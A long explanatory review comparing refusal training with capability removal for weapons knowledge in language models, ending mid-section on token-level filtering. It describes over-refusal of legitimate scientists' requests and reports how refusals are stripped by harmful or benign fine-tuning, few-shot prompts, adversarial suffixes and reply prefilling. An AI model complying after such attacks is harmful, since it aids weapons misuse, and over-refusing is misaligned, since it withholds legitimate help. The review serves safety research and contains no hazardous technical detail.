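# Refusal Training and Capability Removal for Biological, Chemical and Nuclear Weapons Knowledge in Language Models

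## What refusal training and capability removal each change

A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents and absorbs much of the science in them, including some that bears on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Developers who do not want a model to help with such weapons have two broad options. They can train it to refuse, using refusal demonstrations, which are training examples that answer a harmful request with a refusal and usually a reason. Or they can attempt capability removal, which covers any method meant to leave the model without the hazardous knowledge, rather than unwilling to share it.

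Public experiments almost never test real weapons knowledge, because publishing the test would spread the knowledge. Researchers instead use proxy knowledge, which is harmless material closely related to the dangerous kind. Nearly every measurement in this field therefore depends on how well the proxy represents real weapons knowledge, which remains an open question.

### Where each safeguard enters training

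Developers build a model in stages. Pretraining, the first stage, uses by far the most text, mostly from the web, and gradually adjusts the model's parameters to better predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Post-training, the last stage, uses a much smaller set of examples to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. The term is loosely defined, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives a working definition: any intermediate phase that uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training, and that mixes specialised material such as code and mathematics into general text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as strengthening chosen abilities while keeping general ones.

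Refusal training normally happens in post-training, though a developer can also place refusal dialogues in the pretraining data. Data filtering deletes or masks hazardous documents or tokens before or during pretraining, so that the model never learns from them. Mid-training data needs filtering too, since developers often add science at that stage. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered both the 500 billion tokens of web text they used for pretraining and the 50 billion tokens they used for mid-training, about 30% of which came from academic and reference sources. Unlearning edits an already trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge.

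### Willingness times ability

*Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same experiments by EleutherAI, the research group that led them, illustrates the distinction with the example of bomb-making. A model that does not know how to make a bomb is of little use to a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses. In the opposite, more familiar case, a model knows a great deal but declines to share it until someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the refusal.

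A simple model puts the two cases on one scale:

expected harm of a request = *c* × *h*

Here *c* is the chance that the model complies, and *h* is the average harm its help would add beyond what the person could have done without it. Refusal training lowers *c*, and capability removal lowers *h*. In theory the two are interchangeable, since cutting either factor by 99% cuts the product by 99%.

In practice, *c* and *h* behave differently. An attacker can try to raise *c* just by rephrasing a request, which takes little effort, and the model still has the knowledge if it stops refusing. To raise *h* again, someone has to find the missing knowledge and supply it to the model, through further training or in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous-proxy information when given a passage containing it. So *h* depends on the whole system around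 the model, including search tools, as well as on the model's parameters.

Refusal training and capability removal also affect legitimate users differently. A model trained to refuse can still help a virologist or toxicologist if it can distinguish them from an attacker. Often it cannot, which leads to over-refusal, where the model turns down legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones. Capability removal takes the knowledge away from all users, and the model may still give fluent but wrong answers.

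O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works well against precise facts, which come from a small subset of documents, but poorly against propensities such as toxic language, which don't depend on precise facts. They offer this hypothesis to reconcile their results with less encouraging ones from researchers who filtered toxic text. If it holds, weapons science is one of the better targets for removal, because so much of the danger lies in precise details.

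### Why severity changes the comparison

The term *h* is the product of *u*, the rise in the probability that an attack succeeds, and *S*, the damage if it does. If a model already refuses, also removing knowledge that provides a share *r* of its useful help prevents expected harm of *N* × *c* × *r* × *u* × *S* over *N* malicious requests. Removal is worth adding when this prevented harm exceeds *K*, the value that legitimate users lose.

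*K* depends on how much ordinary science the removal damages, and it does not grow with *S*. For a modest harm, a good refusal makes *c* so small that removal would do more harm than it prevents, but the same refusal may be far from adequate for a catastrophic harm. All else equal, a refusal that fails once in 100,000 requests leaves as much expected harm as one that fails once in 100, if the first guards against damage a thousand times worse.

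Refusal is more likely to fail at least once when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1-(1-*p*)^*n*. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model's refusal fails once in every 1,000 attempts. An attacker then has a 9.5% chance of getting at least one answer in 100 attempts, just over 50% in 693, and 63% in 1,000. If the refusal were a hundred times more reliable, the chance would fall to about 1% for 1,000 attempts, but it would be 9.5% again for 10,000.

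Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can understate an attacker's chance of success, because attackers learn from their failures, or overstate it, because some refusals hold every time for a given wording. One success also yields only one answer, and building a weapon takes many steps that no chatbot performs. Still, unlike an average, the formula reflects the fact that an attacker needs only one success and can keep the answer. It doesn't carry over well to knowledge the model truly lacks. A thousand requests for a missing fact produce a thousand guesses, and a person who needed to ask would struggle to recognize a correct one.

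How large *n* can grow depends on how the developer releases the model. People can reach a hosted model only through its developer's service, where the developer can check inputs and outputs, block a suspicious exchange and close the account behind it. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. Nobody counts attempts on a private copy, and its owner doesn't need clever prompts, since further training can strip out the refusals and bring *c* close to 1. The public's remaining protection is removal's effect on *h*, together with the model's tamper resistance, meaning how much further training or other modification a safeguard withstands. The corresponding measure for removal is the recovery cost, meaning the data and computing needed to bring a removed capability back to its original level.

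### Weapons in the developers' safety frameworks

The large developers publish frameworks that name the capabilities they consider most dangerous and the safeguards each one requires. All the main frameworks in 2026 include biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets two thresholds for them. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, and a model crosses it if it can substitute for experts who, by Anthropic's estimate, number only in the hundreds. To indicate the scale of harm, Anthropic cites events with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

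Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats together. A model reaches the framework's critical level for these threats when it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 Google added a lower level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

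Google's reasoning shows why these weapons rank above other misuse. If a model capable of aiding cyberattacks leaks, Google counts on automated defence and social adaptation to absorb part of the damage, but it expects defences against certain CBRN threats to be hard to build. Developers can patch a software flaw within days, but there is no equivalent for a population exposed to a new pathogen. In the terms used above, *S* is large and little can reduce it after the fact, while *u* may be largest for people who had the least expertise.

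Developers' frameworks cover nuclear weapons less consistently than biological and chemical ones. Google's category includes them. Anthropic's two thresholds mention only chemical and biological weapons, although AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a database summary of an earlier version, lists all four CBRN types. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capability as one category, while its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological risk among the areas still under study. The company's newer governance framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to meet Californian and European rules, covers CBRN risks as a whole. OpenAI's coverage may change again, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of its main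 framework.

None of this measures severity. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes its own harm estimates for such scenarios as highly uncertain because historical and empirical data are lacking. The safeguards in the frameworks mostly lower *c* or cap *n*. Google's examples include safety post-training, monitoring, account moderation and user verification; Anthropic's plan relies on access controls, classifiers that guard the model, and a continual search for jailbreaks. These safeguards suit hosted models but do much less for a model that anyone can download.

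### Measuring what a model knows

Researchers call the knowledge a method tries to remove the forget domain and the knowledge it tries to keep the retain domain. In biology the two are closely related, and a method that removes the forget domain by ruining the model's knowledge of all virology has not solved the problem. An experiment therefore needs at least one test for each domain. Most groups test the retain domain with MMLU, a general exam of roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. O'Brien and colleagues also scored high-school and college biology separately, since an average that includes law and history could hide damage there.

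The usual test for the forget domain is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, with 3,668 questions written by specialists at a cost of more than $200,000. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, counts 1,273 questions in biology, 408 in chemistry and 1,987 in cybersecurity. More than half the benchmark is therefore about cybersecurity, and it has no nuclear section.

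Li and colleagues chose questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and had experts remove anything sensitive. They assumed that a model that fails on these questions will also fail on the hazardous knowledge itself. Their one check used 122 biology questions that experts had withheld as too sensitive to publish. A 7-billion-parameter model scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a proxy, but the evidence comes from one small model and covers only biology.

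Each WMDP question has four options, so a method that removed all the tested knowledge should bring a model's score down to about 25%, the level of random guessing. Li and colleagues argue that a low score suggests the model lacks knowledge it would need to do harm, but that a high score doesn't show the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. WMDP therefore estimates only one component of *h*. It gives no information about *c*, because a model that refuses perfectly in conversation can still score well.

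The benchmark also has a flaw that affects every result based on it. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, without any knowledge of biology. They then gave three language models the four options without the question. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three chose correctly on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, where independent guessing would have produced about 20. Some of those correct answers may reflect knowledge, since a model that knows virology can sometimes spot the one true statement among four. Even so, the benchmark is a poor measure of knowledge at low scores, which are the scores removal methods are supposed to produce.

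O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 53% on the full biology set, only seven points above the longest-answer rule. It scored 73% on the 405 suspect questions and 43% on the other 868. The researchers therefore report results on those 868, and also on a version of 1,076 questions that doesn't present the answer options together. For that version, they compare the probability the model gives each answer, corrected for length. The stricter sets make scores from different papers hard to compare. A score of 40% on the reduced set is much better evidence that some knowledge survives than 40% on the original biology questions, which a model could get with a fair amount of knowledge or none.

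## Putting refusals into pretraining data

Further training can easily weaken refusals that a model learned only in post-training, even when nobody intends it to. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request can refuse far less often after a little training on school mathematics. One proposed remedy is to include refusal demonstrations among the web pages used for pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) is the main public test of this idea. Refusal dialogues were one of several changes it made to the training data, so most of its results show the combined effect of those changes.

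### From web page to refusal dialogue

The researchers first scored web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. Text that suits any audience, including children, gets a 0. A 3 covers stereotypes, moderate violence and brief mentions of weaponry, and a 5 covers hate speech, threats and instructions for harmful acts. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample, and its scores served as the reference. Two cheaper classifiers then scored the full corpus, and each passage kept the higher of its two scores because the team was more worried about missing harmful text than about mislabelling harmless text. On held-out samples, the two classifiers together caught 95% of passages with a reference score of 1 or more, but only 75% of those with 3 or more. A profanity checker like the one used to clean an earlier corpus caught 3% and 9%, respectively.

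An 8-billion-parameter language model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3, adding context and using formats such as a podcast script, a textbook chapter or a conversation between parent and child. The instructions required every sentence to be safe even out of context. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, contains 100 billion tokens. In one example, the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains what lynching was. The rewriting was meant to keep the facts, but the published excerpt of this conversation mentions neither the town nor the year.

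A language model turned each passage that scored 4 or 5 into a dialogue in which one speaker makes a request based on the harmful content and the other declines. The second speaker acknowledges the request without judging the person, states clearly that they can't fulfil it, briefly explains why it is harmful, and suggests an alternative where one exists. For variety, the researchers also replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher. These refusal demonstrations make up RefuseWeb, which Maini and colleagues have released publicly, but their paper doesn't state how many tokens of it the model was trained on.

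Another dataset, Moral Education, rewrites the RefuseWeb dialogues as articles like those on educational websites. Each article is about the reason for refusing and no longer contains an exchange between two speakers.

The last change was to insert a warning tag at random positions in harmful text, up to 5% of the text's length, and never in safe text. A model trained on this data learns to predict the tag near harmful content. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses these predictions during generation. At each step, it takes several possible continuations, estimates how likely the tag is to come next after each, discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, and keeps the most probable remaining continuation.

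### Attack success before and after fine-tuning

The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. All of them, including the comparison model pretrained on raw web text, then went through post-training with ordinary refusal examples. The experiment therefore compares refusal training in both pretraining and post-training with refusal training in post-training only.

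The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies, according to another model acting as judge. The researchers measured it straight after pretraining, using unfinished harmful texts for the model to complete, and again after post-training, using four public sets of harmful requests. They repeated the second test after benign fine-tuning, meaning further training on harmless material, in this case a set of school mathematics problems. Maini and colleagues report these rates:

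| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After post-training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The models look almost the same after post-training, so a developer who tested only then would see little reason to change the pretraining data. The difference appears after the mathematics training, which was unrelated to safety.

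The paper's main result, a fall from 38.8% to about 8%, comes from the last row, which includes SafeBeam. The altered training data accounts for 15.8 points of the fall and SafeBeam for another 14.7. The developer of a hosted model can keep SafeBeam on, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can generate text without it, so the relevant figure for a downloaded model is 23.0%.

After benign fine-tuning, the safety-pretrained model without SafeBeam complied with 23.0% of harmful requests, up from 0.7%. Maini and colleagues call the increase for their safety-pretrained models marginal, which understates it. The model held up better than the one with ordinary pretraining, but even with SafeBeam it complied with about one in twelve harmful requests, which is far too many if the requests concern something as severe as a biological weapon.

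### How much the refusals contributed

To separate the ingredients, the researchers added them one at a time and measured attack success after benign fine-tuning, without SafeBeam:

| Pretraining data | Attack success | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
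| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| Plus moral-education articles | 23.0% | −2.1 points |

Adding the refusal dialogues lowered the attack success rate by 8.5 points, a quarter of what remained at that stage. This is the best available estimate of the effect of refusals in pretraining alone. The paper's text attributes the largest gain to moral education and gives a final rate of 20.0%, but its chart shows 23.0%, which matches the main results. With either figure, the refusals lowered the rate more than the moral education articles did. The rise in the second row, where the model saw only safe text, is relevant to a separate dispute about whether exposure to harmful text helps a model refuse.

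The estimate might have been higher or lower if refusals had come before rewriting in the sequence, but no model received refusal dialogues without rewritten text. More importantly, no model received the RefuseWeb dialogues in post-training instead of pretraining, so the 8.5 points could partly reflect extra refusal examples rather than their early placement.

The researchers did run that comparison for the warning tags. Attack success after benign fine-tuning was about 8% with tags in the pretraining data and about 30% with tags only in post-training. Early placement mattered for tags and may well matter for refusals too, but a tag that SafeBeam uses at every step is quite different from a tendency to refuse.

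The refusals did little harm to performance on the tests the team chose. The average across nine general benchmarks was 42.8% with raw text and 42.9% with every dataset included. The school mathematics score fell from 7.7% to 4.7% when the team added the refusals and moral-education articles, though a model this small can barely do those problems. On 300 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the ordinary one. However, the paper's introduction acknowledges a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal.

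### When to introduce them

The first experiment applied every change from the beginning of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point. Several of them had worked on the first experiment, and they reused its datasets and model design. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. The researchers introduced the rewritten text and refusals at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until these were added, the model saw only text that the classifiers had scored as safe. One set of models also received the warning tags, and another did not.

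The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary decoding, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models, both straight after pretraining and after post-training. Models that saw only safe text throughout were the least safe straight after pretraining. Timing made the clearest difference after benign fine-tuning, where starting at about 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting from the beginning worked best at all three stages, perhaps because it gave the model the most time to learn what the tag meant.

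That advantage didn't hold when Sam and colleagues ran an automated search for text that makes a model comply when appended to a request. With ordinary decoding, timing made no noticeable difference to resistance to this attack. With SafeBeam, models that started after 20% or 60% resisted it much better than those that started at the beginning or never did. A developer would have to choose between the schedule that best handles plain requests and the one that best resists this attack.

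Starting early didn't appear to damage general ability. Models that started at the beginning averaged 37.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 36.1% for models trained only on safe text, and scored about twice as high on trivia (12.7% against 6.0%). With ordinary decoding, models that started early also complied slightly more often with harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more harmless requests, but the answers they gave were more often helpful.

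The evidence on timing is weaker than the list of conditions suggests, because models that started the interventions earlier also trained with them for longer. A model that had them from the beginning trained on 600 billion tokens with the interventions in place, compared with 240 billion for one that started 60% of the way through. Sam and colleagues reply that more exposure did not consistently produce safer models. That rules out more exposure always being better, but the same pattern would appear if an intermediate amount worked best. Their error bands for attack success also come from sampling answers five times, so they don't measure variation between separate pretraining runs.

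The study also doesn't establish when refusals in particular should begin, because rewritten text and refusals were always introduced together. Nor did it test adding refusals in mid-training, which many developers would find cheapest. Mid-training made up only about the last 9% of the tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, whereas the latest start that Sam and colleagues tested left 40% of training to go.

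### What a refusal demonstration teaches

The training objective helps explain why refusals might last longer if they come early, and why they don't remove knowledge. For a request *q* followed by a refusal *r*, the model adjusts its parameters to reduce

loss = −log *p*(*q*) − log *p*(*r* | *q*)

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the request, and the second measures how badly it predicts the refusal after seeing the request. Post-training commonly uses only the second term, while pretraining usually uses both because it treats the dialogue like any other text.

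To reduce the second term, the model has to learn whatever distinguishes requests that are refused from requests that are answered, and make refusals more likely after the first kind. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so all other replies together, including helpful ones, become less likely. This lowers *c* in the simple model of expected harm.

The loss doesn't reward the model for forgetting the facts that a helpful reply would contain. The model learned those facts from other documents, which the same training run still rewards it for predicting. The knowledge can therefore resurface in contexts unlike the dialogues, or after further training has weakened the link between request and refusal. Giving a reason for the refusal may help the model refuse new requests, but it doesn't change *h* either.

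Sam and colleagues found some evidence that the interventions improved models' recognition of unsafe text. They trained a simple classifier to tell safe text from unsafe text using only a model's internal activations, and it did better on models that had received the interventions earlier. The improvement was largest when the data included warning tags and slight without them, which suggests that the tags contributed more to recognition than refusals and rewritten text did.

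A model's tendency to refuse can be quite shallow. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) reviews earlier findings that refusal training in post-training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and that a single direction in a model's internal activations can control whether it refuses. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) raises a related concern that methods that teach only an explicit style of refusal may concentrate safety in a small part of the model's internals, where someone with access to the model could easily suppress it.

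Changing the form of refusal training doesn't reliably solve this. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three post-training methods on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. One method, which trained the models on chains of reasoning that justify each safety decision, consistently changed how they computed refusals. But no method met all three of the paper's criteria, which were that refusals not depend on a few fragile components, that the model keep its general ability, and that refusals could still be corrected with small edits. The experiment didn't cover pretraining, so it is only indirect evidence about RefuseWeb.

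Li, Tang and colleagues also built an artificial world, where made-up drugs cause good and bad outcomes, to show how harmful ability can survive when the training text looks harmless. Learning that a drug has a dangerous side effect counts as safe, since patients need to know, but asking which drug would cause a given injury counts as harmful. The researchers trained 135-million-parameter models on several versions of the data, then taught all of them to refuse the harmful questions.

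In one version, they rewrote every harmful statement to describe the outcome as dangerous. The resulting model refused direct requests, but it gave harmful answers 43% of the time when an attacker supplied the opening of its reply, and 62% of the time after benign fine-tuning, because the warnings and refusals had left the link between drug and injury intact. Deleting the harmful statements only lowered these rates to 31% and 43%, because the model could work backwards from the side effects it had learned. This is a toy example with very small models, but real pharmacology and toxicology also contain many facts that are useful in one direction and dangerous in the other.

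### Retests under deliberate attack

Mathematics problems are a mild test, since nobody chose them to break the model's refusals. An attacker with an open-weight model can train it directly on examples of harmful compliance. In an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues did this to two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one pretrained on ordinary data and one on altered data. Their fine-tuning attacks used 3,900 examples and 1,218 training steps. They also tried attacks that don't change the parameters, including prompts containing several examples of compliance.

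The model with altered pretraining was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning but substantially more vulnerable to prompts with examples. O'Brien and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that filtering works better for precise facts than for propensities.

How much the result counts against refusals in pretraining depends on which model they tested. They describe it as trained on data "filtered for toxic and harmful text" but don't say whether it was also trained on RefuseWeb. If it was trained only on safe text, the retest fits Maini and colleagues' own finding that such a model is less safe than one trained on raw text, and reveals little about refusals. If it was the complete version, which includes RefuseWeb, the refusals added very little protection against a deliberate attack.

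In another retest, Li, Tang and colleagues compared SafeLM, the publicly released model from *Safety Pretraining*, with an ordinary model of the same size that they had trained themselves. Both refused nearly all direct requests. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, both complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, and SafeLM still complied with more than 60% when it used SafeBeam. The two models had different training data, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, and the researchers were promoting a rival method. Still, such high rates make it unlikely that early refusals survive a deliberate attempt to remove them.

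Their own method also failed to withstand fine-tuning attacks. It inserts a short verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each stretch of pretraining text, so that the model learns to check what it has just written. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, only 7% of harmful requests succeeded when the developer controlled both the fine-tuning process and how the model ran, but 79.5% succeeded without that control. Even benign fine-tuning raised the rate from zero to about 21%.

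These results are compatible with those of Maini and colleagues. Early safety training can slow the accidental erosion of refusals when a model is fine-tuned on an ordinary task, which is useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model. It seems to be a minor obstacle to someone who has the parameters and wants to remove the refusals.

### How little of this concerns weapons

Almost none of this evidence is about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The instructions for generating RefuseWeb list harassment, hacking, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, disinformation, sexual content and privacy, but not weapons, although some dialogues about physical harm may involve them. Maini and colleagues counted phrases from 14 categories in their training data, including "indiscriminate weapons", but that count doesn't measure how a model responds.

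The scoring method is also a poor fit for weapons science because it mostly detects offensive language, violence, adult themes and encouragement of illegal acts. A technical paper on virology could contain dangerous details and still score 0. It would then enter the training data unchanged instead of being turned into a refusal dialogue. Adding weapons to the RefuseWeb instructions wouldn't fix this without a different way of finding the source text.

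The tests have the same gap. Some of the public request sets include questions about weapons, but the experiments report a single rate for all harms together. The harmful answers that Maini and colleagues give as examples include a defamatory article, a campaign to ridicule overweight people and a poem praising the Nazis. Any fluent model can write those, so most of the harm comes from the model complying. With weapons, the harm also depends on what the model knows, and an attack success rate doesn't distinguish correct answers from confident wrong ones. O'Brien and colleagues' judge did consider correctness in the retest, but the retest used general harmful requests.

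The models had too little scientific knowledge to show whether early refusals hold back real expertise, or whether they damage a working biologist's access to it. The version with all the safety data scored 28.8% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that their method would probably need more work to deal with bioweapons. The obvious next experiment, which none of these groups has run, is to put refusals about weapons into the pretraining data of a model that does well on WMDP, fine-tune it on harmful examples, and measure both its willingness to answer and its remaining knowledge.

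## Filtering hazardous material out of pretraining data

Data filtering is meant to stop a model from learning hazardous facts from its pretraining data, which adding refusal demonstrations to that data doesn't do. Several large developers say they filter their data, but O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. *Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public account of a filter aimed at biological weapons.

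### A blocklist, then a classifier

The pretraining data for *Deep Ignorance* contained about 410 million documents. That was too many for experts to read, and running a large language model on all of them would have taken too much compute. O'Brien and colleagues therefore ran a simple keyword check on every document and a more careful check on those it flagged.

The keyword check uses a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms. The researchers built it from WMDP's biology forget set, a collection of 24,453 research papers that includes those used to write the benchmark's biology questions. A language model searched about 15,000 of these papers for terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, then confirmed that each term by itself was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if the forget set accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers. Any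 pretraining document with two or more listed terms went to the second stage, and the rest, about 92%, passed.

The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that estimates the probability that a document contains proxy knowledge. Its 198,184 training examples included papers from the forget set, ordinary biology papers and web pages. Hazardous content can also appear outside journals, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added these versions to the examples. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and rejects it if any chunk scores above 0.0105, a probability of about 1%.

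If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, such a low threshold makes sense only when keeping a hazardous document is about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. O'Brien and colleagues chose the threshold because it removed about 5% of the mid-training data, rather than deriving it from a ratio like this.

The "strong" filter is the simpler one. It skips the classifier and deletes every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. The "weak" filter treats pretraining data the same way but uses the classifier in mid-training, where it deleted 4.96% of documents. The filters probably deleted a larger share of the text than of the documents, since longer documents are more likely to contain two listed terms.

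Using both stages on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training one model, and the weak filter took 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% went on generating examples for the classifier, which a developer needs to do only once. The filter took a larger share of machine time. O'Brien and colleagues report that it ran on 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,900 GPU-hours, while training a model took about 15,600. These proportions would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text, because the computation needed for filtering doesn't depend on the model's size.

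### Scores before any tampering

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. To match that total, the filtered models saw some of the remaining text more than once. O'Brien and colleagues report these scores before anyone tried to restore the missing knowledge:

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, 868 stricter questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
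| WMDP biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (continuing an everyday scene) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

The strong filter brought the model's WMDP score down to about 25%, the level of guessing, when the model couldn't compare the answer options. The filters removed only about half of its margin above chance when it could compare them. The remaining margin could come from knowledge that got past the filters or from clues in the wording of the options, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

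The filtered models might also have done worse because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the stricter questions. The gap between them stayed the same, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain it.

The general scores barely changed, except that the strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points. The weak filter appears to raise the average of the four general tests from 56.1% to 57.9%, but nearly all of that gain comes from LAMBADA. The paper gives the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 47.1% in one comparison and 51.9% in another, so the gain is probably noise.

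The tests for lost legitimate knowledge are weakest in the subjects where filtering is most likely to cause that loss. O'Brien and colleagues excluded virology and medical genetics from both their biology and non-biology MMLU scores because these subjects overlap with WMDP. This makes the forget and retain domains easier to separate, but neither score measures how well a filtered model would answer a clinical virologist's ordinary questions.

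The unfiltered model also had little expertise to lose. It scored 43% on the 868 stricter questions, while popular open-weight models of similar size scored between 52% and 65%. The researchers stopped training it once it reached 50% on the full biology set so that they could spend their remaining budget on filtering.

### The attempt to teach false biology

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the filtered material with false information. They reasoned that an attacker might find it harder to teach a model the right answers if it had already learned wrong ones. Anthropic had previously used invented documents to change models' beliefs in a proof of concept.

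A language model rewrote the WMDP forget set in two ways. One version replaced advanced facts, names and numbers with plausible falsehoods that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other was close to nonsense and constantly referred to school-level cell biology. The researchers added these documents to the mid-training data of strongly filtered models.

The false documents slightly slowed the models' learning of the real material, as measured by multiple-choice tests. They didn't help on the other tests, and they often raised proxy scores. The researchers suspect that the documents' biological vocabulary made the models better at spotting plausible answers, even though the facts were wrong. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced thousands of unrelated errors instead of a consistent set of false beliefs. A more coherent fictional biology might work better, but they didn't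 test one.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

*Deep Ignorance* covered only biology. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that targeted all four CBRN categories. The researchers had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they generated some. A Claude model produced the harmless examples by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of the model without safety training produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP.

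They compared six ways of detecting harmful text, including matching a list of names, training a simple word-based classifier, and checking whether a model specialised in harmful text predicted a document unusually well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model prompted with a written description of prohibited content, performed best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94.

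This ranking didn't hold on real pretraining data. The large model needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues ran it after the small classifier. The combined filter slightly increased the trained model's score on harmful questions. They suggest this happened because real documents differ from the synthetic ones they had used for testing. They chose the small classifier alone and trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples.

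At the threshold they selected, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they measure it above the 25% that guessing would score:

- without filtering: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- with filtering: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

Subtracting the guessing score is reasonable, but the absolute fall is only 2.9 points, or about three questions in every hundred. Small errors also matter more when the starting margin over guessing is only 8.7 points. Each score has a reported uncertainty of 0.4 points, and shifting the two scores in opposite directions by that amount makes the reduction as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

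The same calculation for the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* gives a 46% reduction in above-chance accuracy on the full set of biology questions, where accuracy fell from 52.8% to 39.9%. This 12.9-point drop is more than four times the drop Anthropic measured, and the *Deep Ignorance* model started with higher accuracy. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored well below the 46% that can be reached on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer.

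Filtering caused no significant drop on any test of harmless capabilities at the selected threshold. Chen and colleagues chose that threshold from several using the same tests, which probably makes its results look slightly better than they should. More aggressive filtering mainly reduced performance on ordinary chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and don't say how much text they deleted. WMDP has no nuclear or radiological questions, so the experiment provides no evidence that the filter removed that knowledge, although it was designed to.

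### Filtering individual tokens

A whole document is often the wrong unit to delete. A history of medicine may contain one paragraph of clinical detail, and a clinical paper may spend pages on statistics. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared deleting documents with deleting tokens. The models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the study tested the removal of medical knowledge instead of weapons knowledge, with biology as the closest subject the models were meant to retain.

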